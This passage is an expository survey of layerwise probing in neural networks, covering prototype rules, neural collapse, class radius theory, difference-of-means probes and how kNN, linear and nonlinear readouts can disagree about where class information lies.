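How the model learned the task also affected where its clusters were strongest. Without examples in the prompt, the adjusted Rand index for subjects in Llama3-8b stayed below 0.27, with a broad plateau that lasted until layer 13. With five solved examples, the index reached 0.82 and peaked at the third or fourth of 32 layers. Fine-tuning instead strengthened the clusters by answer in the late layers. As in the vision result, training on a set of labels made those labels easier to read near the output.

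The effect of the solved examples is harder to interpret because they came from a pool of only five per subject, so prompts on the same subject shared most of their text. The early clusters could partly reflect this shared text rather than a better understanding of the subject. Using different examples for every question would help separate the two explanations.

These clusters are also an exception to the link between class structure and low intrinsic dimension. In Llama3-8b, the dimension rises from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak around layer 16, so the subject clusters are clearest well before the dimension starts to fall.

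### Which token, and where in the block

Two studies of the same network can also find different peaks because they read different vectors. In a vision transformer, the class token starts as the same vector for every image, so no readout can beat chance on it before the first block. The patch tokens contain image information from the start. Doimo's gradual curve therefore shows when the information reaches the class token, which may be later than when it becomes readable from the patches. He notes that averaging the patches would have been equally valid.

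de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, found an extreme difference between tokens. They used Ministral 3, a model with three billion weights that processes images and text. Each prompt contained nine labelled images, three from each of three classes, followed by a tenth image to classify. The labels were made-up words, so the model could identify the right one only from the examples.

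A prototype rule was applied to two vectors for each image, the average of the image's own tokens and the token for the colon after the word "label". At most layers, the rule was about as accurate on the averaged image tokens as the model itself, which scored 82.4%. On the colon token it was close to chance, even though the model predicts the label there.

The colon's activations did contain the class information, but only in a few directions. de Senneville and colleagues used thousands of classification tasks to train a linear projection from the token's 3,072 activations to 128 values. The accuracy of prototypes on the projected vectors began to rise at layer 6 and peaked at about 90% at layer 16, above the model's own accuracy. Only about ten directions contributed much. This resembles the earlier example, in which 200 noisy activations hid an informative one.

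The choice of prototype rule may have exaggerated the failure at the colon. The rule picked the class whose mean had the largest dot product with the new vector, without the Euclidean rule's correction for long means. The image tokens did well under the same rule, but subtracting the overall mean first might have improved the result for the colon.

Removing the 15 most important of these directions at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 12.9 points, while removing 128 random directions lowered it by 1.9. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions. But accuracy remained near 70%, well above the 33% expected from guessing, so the model must also have other ways to solve the task.

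The site within a block matters as well. Odonnat and colleagues compared eight sites in every block, including the outputs of the attention step, the normalisation layers and the small network that follows attention. In vision models, the best site was most often inside that network, just after its nonlinear step. It was best in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 5.9% for the block output. This site usually has more activations than the block output, which gives the probe more inputs, so the result doesn't show that it would still be better with the same number of activations.

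In language models, the best site was usually the second normalisation layer, which is as wide as the block output. At 60% of the depth, it beat the last block's output by 2.4 points on average. The block output at the same depth beat the last one by only 0.5 points, and in the smallest Llama3 model it was 1.1 points worse. Much of the advantage of probing inside the network therefore depends on the site as well as the layer. The normalisation layer may do better because it makes the token vectors similar in length before they are averaged, so a few very long vectors can't dominate the average.

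### Training time

The curve can change shape during training. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes throughout the training of a small vision transformer. At first, probe accuracy rose at all the blocks they measured. Later it kept rising in the deeper blocks but fell in the early ones, even as the network as a whole improved.

Versions of the network with 4, 8 and 12 blocks all lost separability in their early blocks, as did the 12-block version when trained on a second dataset, so neither depth nor the choice of dataset seems to explain the loss. In ResNet-50, separability rose throughout training at every layer measured.

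Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that transformers learn differently because they have to learn to use local image regions, whereas convolutional networks have this built in. They cite a 2021 study by Raghu and colleagues, which found that early transformer layers attend both to nearby patches and to the whole image, while later layers attend mostly to the whole image. This could explain the fall, but Fröhlich and colleagues did not test it by changing the attention. The two networks were also trained very differently. On the same dataset, the transformer trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and ResNet-50 for 71, with different batch sizes and learning rates. A ResNet trained for as long might show a similar fall.

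Doimo found late changes in iGPT too. The first peak in its intrinsic dimension had formed after about a quarter of training. The second, near layer 41, developed over the rest of training, leaving a minimum between the two. He hypothesises that the network first learns abstract features and then refines the details of the images it generates.

*Growing to See* (2026) starts with a smaller vision transformer and enlarges it during pretraining. This generally made the intermediate layers better for classification than those of networks trained at full size from the start. With one growth method, Stacking, the advantage was much weaker after 500,000 training steps than after 50,000. Comparing two networks' layers at an early checkpoint may therefore not predict how they will compare at the end of training.

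### Late drops in language models

Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* probed four language models for the type of task in a prompt, such as spatial navigation or logical reasoning. In Mistral-7B, probe accuracy dropped in the late layers. Bouwens defined the categories, so the drop could have the same cause as the falls on unfamiliar classes in vision. The last layers may discard distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. Bouwens makes no causal claim, however, and this explanation wouldn't show why the drop stood out in Mistral-7B, since the other models had the same kind of objective.

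The scale of the activations could also explain the drop in the Mistral-7B curve. Bouwens's study has only 215 prompts in 16 categories, about 13 each, and its detailed rankings depend heavily on preprocessing. Rankings from standardised activations correlated at only 0.29 with those from raw activations, and at 0.10 with those from vectors scaled to length 1. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late phases rather than exact layers. Repeating the Mistral-7B curve under all three scalings would show whether the drop depends on the scaling.

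## When class means are enough: prototype rules across depth

A prototype rule draws its boundaries from the class means alone, while a linear probe can place them anywhere. At each layer, we subtract prototype accuracy from probe accuracy on the same held-out examples to measure how much of the linear class structure the means fail to capture. In TabICLv2, for example, this gap shrinks from 7.7 points on the row vectors entering the main blocks to 0.5 at the last block.

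### When the gap is zero

Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes share the within-class covariance S, and Δ is the difference between their means. The accuracies are:

- prototype rule: Φ(‖Δ‖² / (2√(ΔᵀSΔ)))
- best linear rule: Φ(½√(ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ))

These are equal whenever SΔ is a multiple of Δ, that is, whenever the line between the class means runs along an axis of the class clouds. Round clouds always meet this condition, but stretched clouds can too. In the earlier example of stretched classes, the prototype rule scored 74.5% and the best linear rule 97.9%. If we move the means from (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 1) and (0, −1) without changing the shape of the clouds, both rules score Φ(2) ≈ 97.7%.

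A gap of zero therefore doesn't show that the classes are compact. It doesn't show that they are well separated either, because both readouts can be equally inaccurate. A small labelled set can also make the gap look smaller than it is, since estimation error usually reduces the probe's accuracy more than the prototypes'. If the gap grows as we add examples, the smaller set led us to underestimate it.

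### The four properties of neural collapse

Training a network on class labels can bring the gap close to zero at its last layer. Papyan and colleagues studied what they call the terminal phase of training, which begins when a network stops making errors on its training examples. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets with equally common classes, for 300 or 350 epochs. Four things happened to the last-layer activations in this phase:

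- NC1: within-class variability became negligible compared with the differences between class means.
- NC2: the class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- NC3: each class's weight vector in the network's final classifier lined up with that class's mean.
- NC4: the network's decisions approached those of the prototype rule.

In the NC2 arrangement of *C* classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/(*C* − 1). Three means form an equilateral triangle around the overall mean, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees.

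To measure NC1, Papyan and colleagues use

tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, tr adds up the diagonal entries, and † marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. This measure counts variability only in the directions in which the class means differ. A class could spread widely in every other direction and still have an NC1 of zero.

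NC4 follows from the other properties. Let μ be the overall mean. In a collapsed network, the final classifier's score for class *c* is, apart from a constant and a common scale,

(μ_c − μ) · (h − μ)

As shown earlier, the prototype rule picks the class with the largest value of μ_c · h − ½‖μ_c‖². If we subtract the overall mean from the activations and the class means, the first term becomes the score above, and the second is the same for every class because the centred means have equal lengths. The class with the highest score is then the one with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues prove that NC1 and NC2 lead to NC3 and NC4 if the final classifier is either the best least-squares fit to the activations or the one with the widest margin between classes. They assume NC1 and NC2, so the proof doesn't show why training produces them.

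They also argue that collapse improves performance on new images. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 points between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. But they chose each learning rate by its test error in the last epoch, which favours that epoch. Even so, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet.

### Collapse in earlier layers

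Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, measured how often the prototype rule at each layer disagreed with the network's final answer. They used ResNets on five image datasets and BERT on four two-class text tasks. Disagreement was generally lower in deeper layers, on both training and test data, and they conjecture that it keeps falling during the terminal phase of training.

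They then added a term to the training loss that penalised the distance between each activation vector and its class mean, from a chosen layer onwards. Final test accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.7% on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, but only from 99.61% to 99.69% on MNIST. They chose the penalty's strength and starting layer using the test set, so part of the gain may come from that choice.

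Galanti and colleagues used the same idea to define a measure of depth. A network's ε-effective depth is the first layer at which the prototype rule misclassifies at most a share ε of the *training* examples. If no layer qualifies, the effective depth is the total number of layers.

They trained convolutional networks of various depths on CIFAR-10. In networks with at least eight hidden layers, prototypes classified nearly 100% of the training images correctly from the eighth layer onwards. Adding layers hardly changed the effective depth, either here or on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Masarczyk and colleagues similarly found that extra layers lengthen only the part of the network after the point where a linear probe reaches nearly full accuracy.

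*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) tracks the separate properties of neural collapse through a fully connected network with six hidden layers, a VGG11 and a ResNet18. On most of the five image datasets, NC1 fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept improving through the later layers. The prototype rule's disagreement with the network levelled off later than NC1, which makes sense because wider angles also help the rule.

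The disagreement reached zero well before the end of the network on MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100. In the CIFAR-100 networks, NC1 did not clearly fall during training, so prototypes can reproduce a network's decisions even when this measure of variability stays high.

Two studies from 2026 confirm parts of this picture. *Topological Neural Collapse* trained fully connected networks of the same size as Parker and colleagues' and found that NC1 fell with depth and, at every layer, with further training. At the last hidden layer, NC1 fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and disagreement with the prototype rule fell from about 90%, roughly what unrelated guesses among ten classes would give, to below 0.1%.

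*Flat oceans* (2026) compared small fully connected networks using three nonlinear activation functions, which are applied after each layer's weighted sums, with a control network that had no nonlinear step. Classes became concentrated with all three functions, to a degree that varied with the function and the layer. The control did not show comparable concentration. We would expect this because a network without a nonlinear step can only apply one linear map to its input, which limits how far it can shrink the classes relative to the distances between their means.

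Layers may also collapse at different times. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. They call this cascading collapse and present it as a preliminary result from a single experiment.

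### Training data and new data

Parker and colleagues measured collapse only on training examples, as did *Topological Neural Collapse*, and collapse on training examples can reflect memorisation. Galanti and colleagues showed this by replacing some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Prototypes could still separate the training classes at the last hidden layer, even though the random labels were unrelated to the images.

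The random labels did affect the earlier layers. On MNIST, with ε = 0.01, the effective depth of a ten-layer network was 5 with clean labels and 10 with 2% random labels. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.02, it rose from 5 to 6 with 10% or 25% random labels. The network seems to need more layers to fit labels unrelated to the images. The layer at which training classes collapse may therefore be a better indicator of generalisation than collapse at the final layer.

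Galanti and colleagues used this to derive an upper bound on test error. Suppose a network mislabels a share *p* of a second dataset. A network of the same effective depth can then fit that dataset with a share *p* of its labels wrong, because the first network's answers are such a labelling. If fitting labels with that many random mistakes normally takes a deeper network, the true error is probably below *p*. The argument assumes that the network's mistakes are spread evenly over images and classes. Their best estimates of the bound were 10% on MNIST, 20% on Fashion-MNIST and 53% on CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 0.7%, 10% and 26%. These estimates are loose, but the older bounds they compared all exceeded 100%.

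Hui and colleagues separate collapse on training data from two kinds of collapse on new data. In the strong kind, every new input lands exactly on the mean of its most probable class. They argue that this is impossible in practice, because it would require even a network trained on ten examples to classify as well as any classifier could. In the weak kind, every new input lands on one of the class points, but not necessarily the right one.

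They trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs on five image datasets to almost zero training loss and found neither kind of collapse on test images. Within-class variability usually shrank to almost nothing on the training images but levelled off at a much higher value on the test images. Larger training sets lowered the test variability and raised the training variability.

This is consistent with Papyan and colleagues, who measured NC4 on test images and found that the network and the prototype rule came to agree, because the derivation of NC4 holds for any activation vector h. If the final classifier's weights match class means of equal length, the network and the prototype rule have the same boundaries, so they agree even on test images far from every class mean. High agreement on test data therefore doesn't show that the test data has collapsed or that the shared answers are correct.

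Collapse can also discard distinctions that matter for another task. Hui and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned them to recognise eight individual classes. Networks fine-tuned from more collapsed checkpoints were less accurate, but those checkpoints had generally also trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't isolate collapse as the cause.

*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that a very wide three-layer network trained with squared-error loss can reach both NC1 and vanishing test error. Much of the earlier theory treated the last-layer activations as free variables rather than as functions of an input, so it could not address new inputs. The proof does not show that collapse causes good generalisation, or the reverse.

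For a layerwise study, the safest approach is to measure variability on held-out inputs. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) does this for a ResNet18 on corrupted photographs. For each pair of classes, it compares the variance within the classes with the squared distance between their means, then averages over all pairs. Unlike the NC1 formula, this measure includes variability in every direction.

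### Class radius and accuracy

Many networks never reach collapse, especially those trained without class labels. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* notes that the feature layers of real networks do not support the idea that within-class variability becomes irrelevant. Avidan and colleagues therefore developed a theory of prototype accuracy for classes that still have substantial spread.

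They standardise the activations and split each vector into its class mean and a residual, the difference from that mean. The class radius R is the typical length of a residual divided by the length of the class mean, or more exactly

R² = (average of ‖h − μ_c‖²) / ‖μ_c‖²

In their simplest model, every coordinate of every class mean is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1, and every coordinate of a residual has variance R². There are N activations and P classes. The cosine prototype rule gives the true class a score with a mean of about √N and a variance of R². A competing class gets a score with a mean of 0 and a variance of R² + 1, where the extra 1 comes from chance overlap between the class means. The true class must beat all P − 1 competitors, so the accuracy is

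E_z[Φ((√N + Rz) / √(R² + 1))^(P−1)]

where E_z is the average over a standard normal variable z. For two classes, the difference between the scores has a mean of √N and a variance of 2R² + 1, and the formula reduces to

Φ(√N / √(2R² + 1))

With N = 100 and R = 10, this is Φ(10/√201) = Φ(0.705) ≈ 76%. The same radius has much less effect in a wider layer:

| Radius | 100 activations | 4,096 activations |
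|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 100% |
| 30 | 59.3% | 93.4% |

A residual in a random direction has only a small component along any one class mean, and this component shrinks relative to the mean's length as the number of dimensions grows.

### Why real classes do worse

Under this model, DINOv3, with 4,096 activations and 1,000 ImageNet classes, should make almost no prototype errors until the radius reaches about 20. Its actual radii range from 0.4 to 4.3, yet average accuracy falls from 100% to 61% across that range. Radius alone is also a poor predictor of accuracy for individual classes. Among 89 classes with a radius between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranges from 61.8% to 99.6%.

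The model fails because real residuals don't point in random directions. For each class, Avidan and colleagues found the competing class mean along which the residuals vary most. This direction accounts for roughly 1.4% of the residual variance, about 59 times the share that a random direction would. The main competitors are usually similar or related classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs for leopards. Those for king crabs include plates, presumably because the two often appear in the same photograph.

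The rotation test described earlier confirms this explanation. It raised prototype accuracy from 85.5% to 100% in DINOv3 and from 54.0% to 100% in the language model Qwen3-8B. When Avidan and colleagues also enlarged the residuals, the rotated data followed the simple formula closely. Rotating the class means as well made almost no difference.

The perfect score isn't surprising given the formula, since DINOv3's average radius of 1.5 is far too small to cause errors in 4,096 random dimensions. The test shows that prototype errors come from the direction of the spread, not its amount. The rotations can't be used to improve a classifier, because each class has its own and we would need to know an input's class before rotating it.

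Enlarging the residuals *without* rotating them reduced accuracy to 39.2%, where it levelled off, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. In 93% of the classes, the residuals vary more along the class's own mean than along any other class's mean. A very large residual therefore tends to give its own class the highest score when it points towards that mean, and to rule the class out when it points away.

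With a single competitor, their theory predicts an accuracy of

Φ((1 − g) / (R √(σ_k² + σ_r² − 2ρσ_kσ_r)))

Here g is the cosine between the two class means, σ_k² and σ_r² are the shares of residual variance along the true and competing class means, and ρ is the correlation between the residual's components along those two means. The full version combines 20 competitors per class, which is enough because about 14 competitors account for 90% of the closest contests for an average DINOv3 class.

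Across 36 vision, audio and language models, the full formula overestimated accuracy by an average of six points, because real residuals take extreme values more often than Gaussian ones. Avidan and colleagues corrected this by fitting one number per model that enlarges all of the model's radii. They fitted it to the same accuracies that the theory then predicts, so the match in average accuracy is partly a result of the fit. The predictions for individual classes are better evidence, because they correlate with the actual accuracies at about 0.95, which one adjustment per model could hardly produce.

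### Less variability, lower accuracy

The theory helps to explain how prototype accuracy can fall in the last layers even while the classes become more compact. These are averages over classes for some of the last blocks of Qwen3-32B, where the task is to predict the next word from 320 options:

| Block | Radius | σ_r for the main competitor | σ_k / σ_r | Prototype accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
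| 58 | 2.40 | 0.172 | 0.993 | 52.1% |
| 61 | 2.20 | 0.175 | 1.007 | 56.6% |
| 63 | 2.16 | 0.191 | 0.894 | 52.8% |
| 64 | 2.10 | 0.224 | 0.754 | 47.0% |

From block 61 to block 64, the radius shrinks by 5%, but σ_r grows by 28%. The spread towards the main competitor, Rσ_r, therefore rises from 0.385 to 0.470. If we put these averages and the published values of g and ρ into the one-competitor formula, the predicted accuracy falls from 89% to 86%. Both predictions are much higher than the measured accuracies because the formula includes only one of the 319 competitors.

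A final normalisation step might account for some of the drop at block 64, but accuracy was already falling at blocks 62 and 63. Prototypes were usually most accurate one to three layers before the end in the autoregressive models, but they were most accurate at the last layer in the DINOv3 transformers.

Radius and accuracy show the same mismatch across model sizes. The average radius rose from 1.98 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 2.20 in the largest, while prototype accuracy rose from 41% to 57%. A falling radius across layers or models is therefore not enough to show that prototypes work better.

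### What the probe's lead may mean

Besides the accuracy gaps mentioned earlier, Avidan and colleagues calculated how strongly the accuracies of prototypes and the trained linear classifier correlate across classes, which shows whether the two methods find the same classes difficult:

| Models | Number | Gap | Correlation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 15 | 4.7 points | 0.87 |
| Audio | 3 | 8.8 points | 0.82 |
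| Autoregressive language models | 14 | 6.3 points | 0.76 |
| Bidirectional language models | 4 | 12.1 points | 0.58 |

The gaps behind the vision average differ greatly by training method. They are −0.5, −0.1 and 1.6 points for the three networks trained on class labels, and between 2.8 and 10.0 points for the DINOv3 transformers, which were trained without labels. Neural collapse would produce this pattern. However, the test uses the standard ImageNet training set of roughly 1.28 million photographs, so at least two of the three label-trained networks, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50, had already been trained on these images and their labels. Even the images held out from the readout were in those networks' training data, and the gap might be larger on new photographs.

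Within the DINOv3 transformers, the gap shrinks from 10.0 points in the smallest model to about 3 in the three largest. Class means can therefore become nearly sufficient even in a network trained without labels.

The bidirectional language models, which fill in a masked word, have the largest gap even though their prototypes are fairly accurate, averaging 71.5% compared with 52.2% in the autoregressive models. The trained classifier must be using differences that the class means don't capture, and the low correlation suggests that those differences help with some words much more than others.

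The classes may be stretched at an angle to the lines between their means. Whitened prototypes would test this, since they should close most of the gap if the stretching is similar across classes. Alternatively, a class may contain several clusters, because Avidan and colleagues group "say", "says" and "said" under one label. A bidirectional model reads the words on both sides of the missing word, so it can often tell which form fits and may keep the forms apart. Whitening would help less in that case, and fitting a separate prototype for each form would be a better test.

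Some of the difference between the autoregressive and bidirectional models could also come from the choice of layer, if Avidan and colleagues chose it differently for the two groups. For the autoregressive models, they used the layer where prototypes did best. Their description of the method gives the final layer for the bidirectional models, although a figure caption says "best layer" for these as well.

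### Difference-of-means probes in language models

Many studies of language models use a two-class version of the prototype rule, which scores a new representation h by θ · h, where θ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the class means. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) calls this a mass-mean probe and credits it to Li and colleagues and to Marks and Tegmark, whose papers both first appeared in 2023. It uses the method to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, fitting each probe to 1,600 sentences and repeating the process 100 times.

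This probe has the same direction as the prototype rule but not always the same boundary. It predicts class 1 when θ · h > 0, while the prototype rule does so when

θ · h > ½(‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²)

The mass-mean probe and the prototype rule have the same boundary only if the two class means have equal norm. Suppose a layer has one activation, with class means of 10 and 12 and very little spread. Then θ = 12 − 10 = 2 and every score is positive, so the mass-mean probe assigns everything to class 1 and is right half the time. The prototype rule puts the boundary at 11 and makes almost no errors. Subtracting the midpoint of the two class means from the activations first removes the problem. AUC doesn't depend on where the boundary is, so it would be perfect here with or without this step.

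*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can find a better direction than the difference of means when the means don't capture the best separation. This advantage doesn't always appear in practice. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two methods on medical questions in four language models, using the same training data and layer for both. Averaged over models and writing styles, the AUC was 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the difference of means. When the probes used the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question, the AUCs fell to 0.652 and 0.679.

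The methods differed clearly in only one writing style, labelled "note", where the difference of means was better in all four models, by an average of 0.070. The logistic probe may have relied on details of the training text that don't carry over to notes. This is more plausible than the paper's explanation, which is that the difference of means has no penalty setting. A stronger L2 penalty moves a logistic probe *towards* the difference of means, so the penalty itself is unlikely to be the problem. Refitting the probe with several stronger penalties would test whether it relied on such details, because its score on notes should then rise towards that of the difference of means.

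## Wrong conclusions from a single readout, and how to check them

A readout's score describes one classifier on one layer, but people often draw broader conclusions from it. Each of the plausible conclusions below was wrong in at least one case when researchers measured the same networks a second way.

### "The neighbours have other labels, so the information is gone"

*Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, from the University of Toronto, examines whether vision transformers retain artistic style. The test images show everyday objects redrawn in many styles, so each image has an object label and an independent style label. At each layer, the researchers found the nearest neighbour of each image's class token by cosine distance. In the late layers of all five models, the neighbour had the same style less than 1% of the time, which suggests that these layers discard style.

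They then trained a linear map from the token's 768 activations to 256 numbers, using a loss that pulled images of the same style together. In a nearest-neighbour search on the mapped vectors, the neighbour had the same style about 88% of the time. A linear map can't add information that the token lacks, so the late layers must still contain information about style.

A small calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose that changing the object adds 100 to the squared distance between two images, while changing the style adds only 1. An image's nearest neighbours then show the same object in other styles. If the dataset contains each picture only once per style, a nearest-neighbour search would almost never find the right style, and would score below chance. A linear map that shrinks the object directions by a factor of 100 reduces their contribution to the squared distance from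 100 to 0.01, so the nearest neighbours now share the style. The low score without the map therefore shows that the object dominates the distances, not that style is missing.

The mapped vectors also keep some information about the object. As the researchers used deeper layers and larger maps, the remaining style mistakes more often showed an object of the same class as the query. *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* likewise finds that vision encoders strongly preserve style. Neither result shows that training produced the style information, since brushwork and colour are easy to detect in the pixels. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network would test whether it did.

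### "The model with the higher kNN score has the better representations"

Developers often rank image models by one readout, but the ranking can change with the readout. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares kNN and linear probes with an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each image patch before it applies a linear classifier. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

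| Model | kNN | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (base size) | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| BYOL | 64.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| BEiTv2 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| AIMv2 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 85.9 |
| SigLIP | 83.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 |

BEiTv2 is behind DINO and iBOT by kNN but ahead of both by linear probe. SigLIP leads AIMv2 by kNN, trails it by linear probe and is slightly ahead again with the attentive probe. MAE's position changes most, from 18.7 points behind BYOL by kNN to half a point ahead with the attentive probe. MAE's training doesn't directly reward summarising the image in a single vector. Much of the class information stays spread over the patches, where a readout of one summary vector can't use it well.

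This makes another of the University of Toronto's results hard to interpret. On line drawings of scenes, raw retrieval found the right category 97.9% of the time for DINOv3 and 25.5% for MAE. MAE may be worse at recognising sketches, but kNN underestimates it so badly on photographs that a gap in kNN accuracy isn't enough to show this.

*Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent case in which the ranking of two methods depends on the readout. Its Half-Swingers method alters and masks each image in two ways, then reconstructs both versions using the class token from only one of them. After 800 epochs, it scored 4.2 points higher than a matched MAE on ImageNet with kNN, but lower with a linear probe (63.9% against 65.0%). This is probably because the method encourages similar tokens for different views of an image, which helps kNN by reducing irrelevant variation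 in the distances. A linear probe can learn to ignore much of that variation anyway.

The choice of networks may exaggerate the disagreement. Fuller and colleagues trained each method with nine combinations of image alteration and masking, then selected the best combination by average score on ten tasks. All ten tasks use nearest neighbours or rank images by similarity, so the linear-probe comparison uses networks selected for their performance on distance-based tasks. The kNN lead at 800 epochs was only 0.5 points when averaged over all nine combinations.

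Neither readout reliably predicts how well a network will do after fine-tuning. Half-Swingers and MAE had almost the same ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, at 83.1% and 83.0%. In another experiment, Fuller and colleagues used a variant that always swaps the two class tokens, and applied the same alteration to both views. This lowered kNN accuracy on the class token from 39.2% to 11.7%, yet the network had the highest fine-tuned accuracy in that set of experiments, 82.0%.

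Rankings don't always change with the readout. *Less Is More* (2026) compares ways of selecting satellite images for training and reports that kNN largely agrees with linear probing, with every selected subset beating the full archive under both. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) finds that linear classifiers usually beat kNN when training started from ImageNet weights, but that this result was less stable when training started from random weights. We should trust a ranking more when several readouts agree on it, especially if the models had different training objectives.

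### "A linear probe fails, so the layer lacks the class"

Linear probes can fail completely on a feature that a network stores very precisely. Suppose a small text classifier has to detect whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country, and stores both answers as a position along one direction:

| | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 3 |
| No food | −1 | −3 |

The sign of the position gives the food label, so a linear probe reads it perfectly. The country label depends on the magnitude. If the four combinations are equally common, texts with a country and texts without one both have an average position of zero, and a logistic probe does no better than chance. But the squared position is 1 for texts with a country and 9 for the rest, so a probe that also receives the square can separate the two groups with a threshold of 5.

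A kNN readout would work if it used only this direction. But if the layer also had 200 activations that varied strongly for other reasons, they would dominate the distances, and kNN would also perform near chance. All three readouts would then fail, even though a single squared quantity identifies the class perfectly.

A quadratic probe can find such features without knowing the direction in advance. Its score is

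hᵀAh + w · h + b

where A is a symmetric matrix that the probe learns. The eigenvectors of A are the directions whose squares affect the score, and the eigenvalues give the size and sign of each effect. In the food and country example, one eigenvalue would be much larger than the others. However, A has as many distinct entries to learn as the covariance matrix used for whitening, so it usually makes sense to reduce the number of dimensions first, although PCA may discard the direction that matters.

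Real networks show milder versions of this failure. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* fits two support vector machines to encoders for particle-detector data, one linear and one with a radial-basis kernel. The kernel version scores a new point by a weighted sum of its similarities to stored examples,

exp(−γ‖h − h_i‖²)

so its boundary can curve. One task is to sort oxygen-16 events by whether they have up to two particle tracks, three, or more. Always choosing the most common class would score 48.2%. These are the accuracies and macro F1 scores:

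| Encoder | Linear accuracy | Curved accuracy | Linear F1 | Curved F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, untrained | 60.1% | 66.5% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| ResNet, trained | 70.1% | 78.2% | 62.6% | 69.6% |
| PointNet, untrained | 80.1% | 83.9% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| PointNet, trained | 83.5% | 88.9% | 79.4% | 86.2% |

The trained ResNet gains about eight points in accuracy and seven in F1 from the curved boundary, so a linear probe alone would underestimate how much class structure it has. The untrained ResNet gains six points in accuracy but loses two in F1. On the untrained network, the curved classifier probably got more events right by predicting the common classes more often, which is not evidence of curved class structure.

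Both classifiers used fixed settings, so tuning the linear one might narrow the gaps. The choice of encoder matters more here than the choice of readout. An untrained PointNet with a linear boundary is more accurate than a trained ResNet with a curved one, although the PointNet encoder has about 84,000 weights and the ResNet has 21 million.

### How powerful should a probe be?

If curved boundaries reveal more, it may seem best to use the most powerful probe available. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for exactly this when the aim is to measure information. No probe's expected log loss on new data can be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the representation. Therefore

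information about the label ≥ uncertainty before seeing h − log loss of the probe

With two equally common classes, the initial uncertainty about the label is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.60, the layer holds at least 0.09 nats of information about the label. If a stronger probe lowers the loss to 0.20, that lower bound rises to 0.49, so the first bound was correct but much less informative.

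The input holds at least as much information about the classes as any later layer, so a powerful enough probe with enough data could classify the raw pixels without using the network's later layers. Its accuracy would then be nearly the same at every layer, or even fall with depth, and we would learn little about where the network makes the classes easy to read. Stronger probes can also memorise more, a problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address.

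One reason to prefer linear probes in many networks is that each unit in a fully connected layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can pick up a linearly readable class in one step. Linear probes are a less suitable standard for TabPFN-3, whose last step is a soft nearest-neighbour vote. A distance-based readout is closer to what that model can use.

To locate class structure, we would therefore start with the simple readouts and add a stronger probe only where they fail. If the stronger probe succeeds, the layer contains the class in a form that the simple readouts can't detect. If it also fails, the class may be absent, or the probe may need more data.

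### "A linear probe succeeds, so each class forms a group"

A linear probe can succeed even when classes don't form separate clusters, because it needs only a boundary between them. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained networks on broad image categories, each containing several narrower classes. They then clustered the representations within each category without labels and checked whether the clusters matched the narrower classes.

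In a ResNet-50 with 13 broad categories of four classes each, linear-probe accuracy on the narrower classes rose at almost every layer. The match between clusters and classes also tended to rise, but it fluctuated much more, even between layers of the same size. Someone looking only at probe accuracy could therefore see steady progress at a layer where the classes had become harder to find by clustering.

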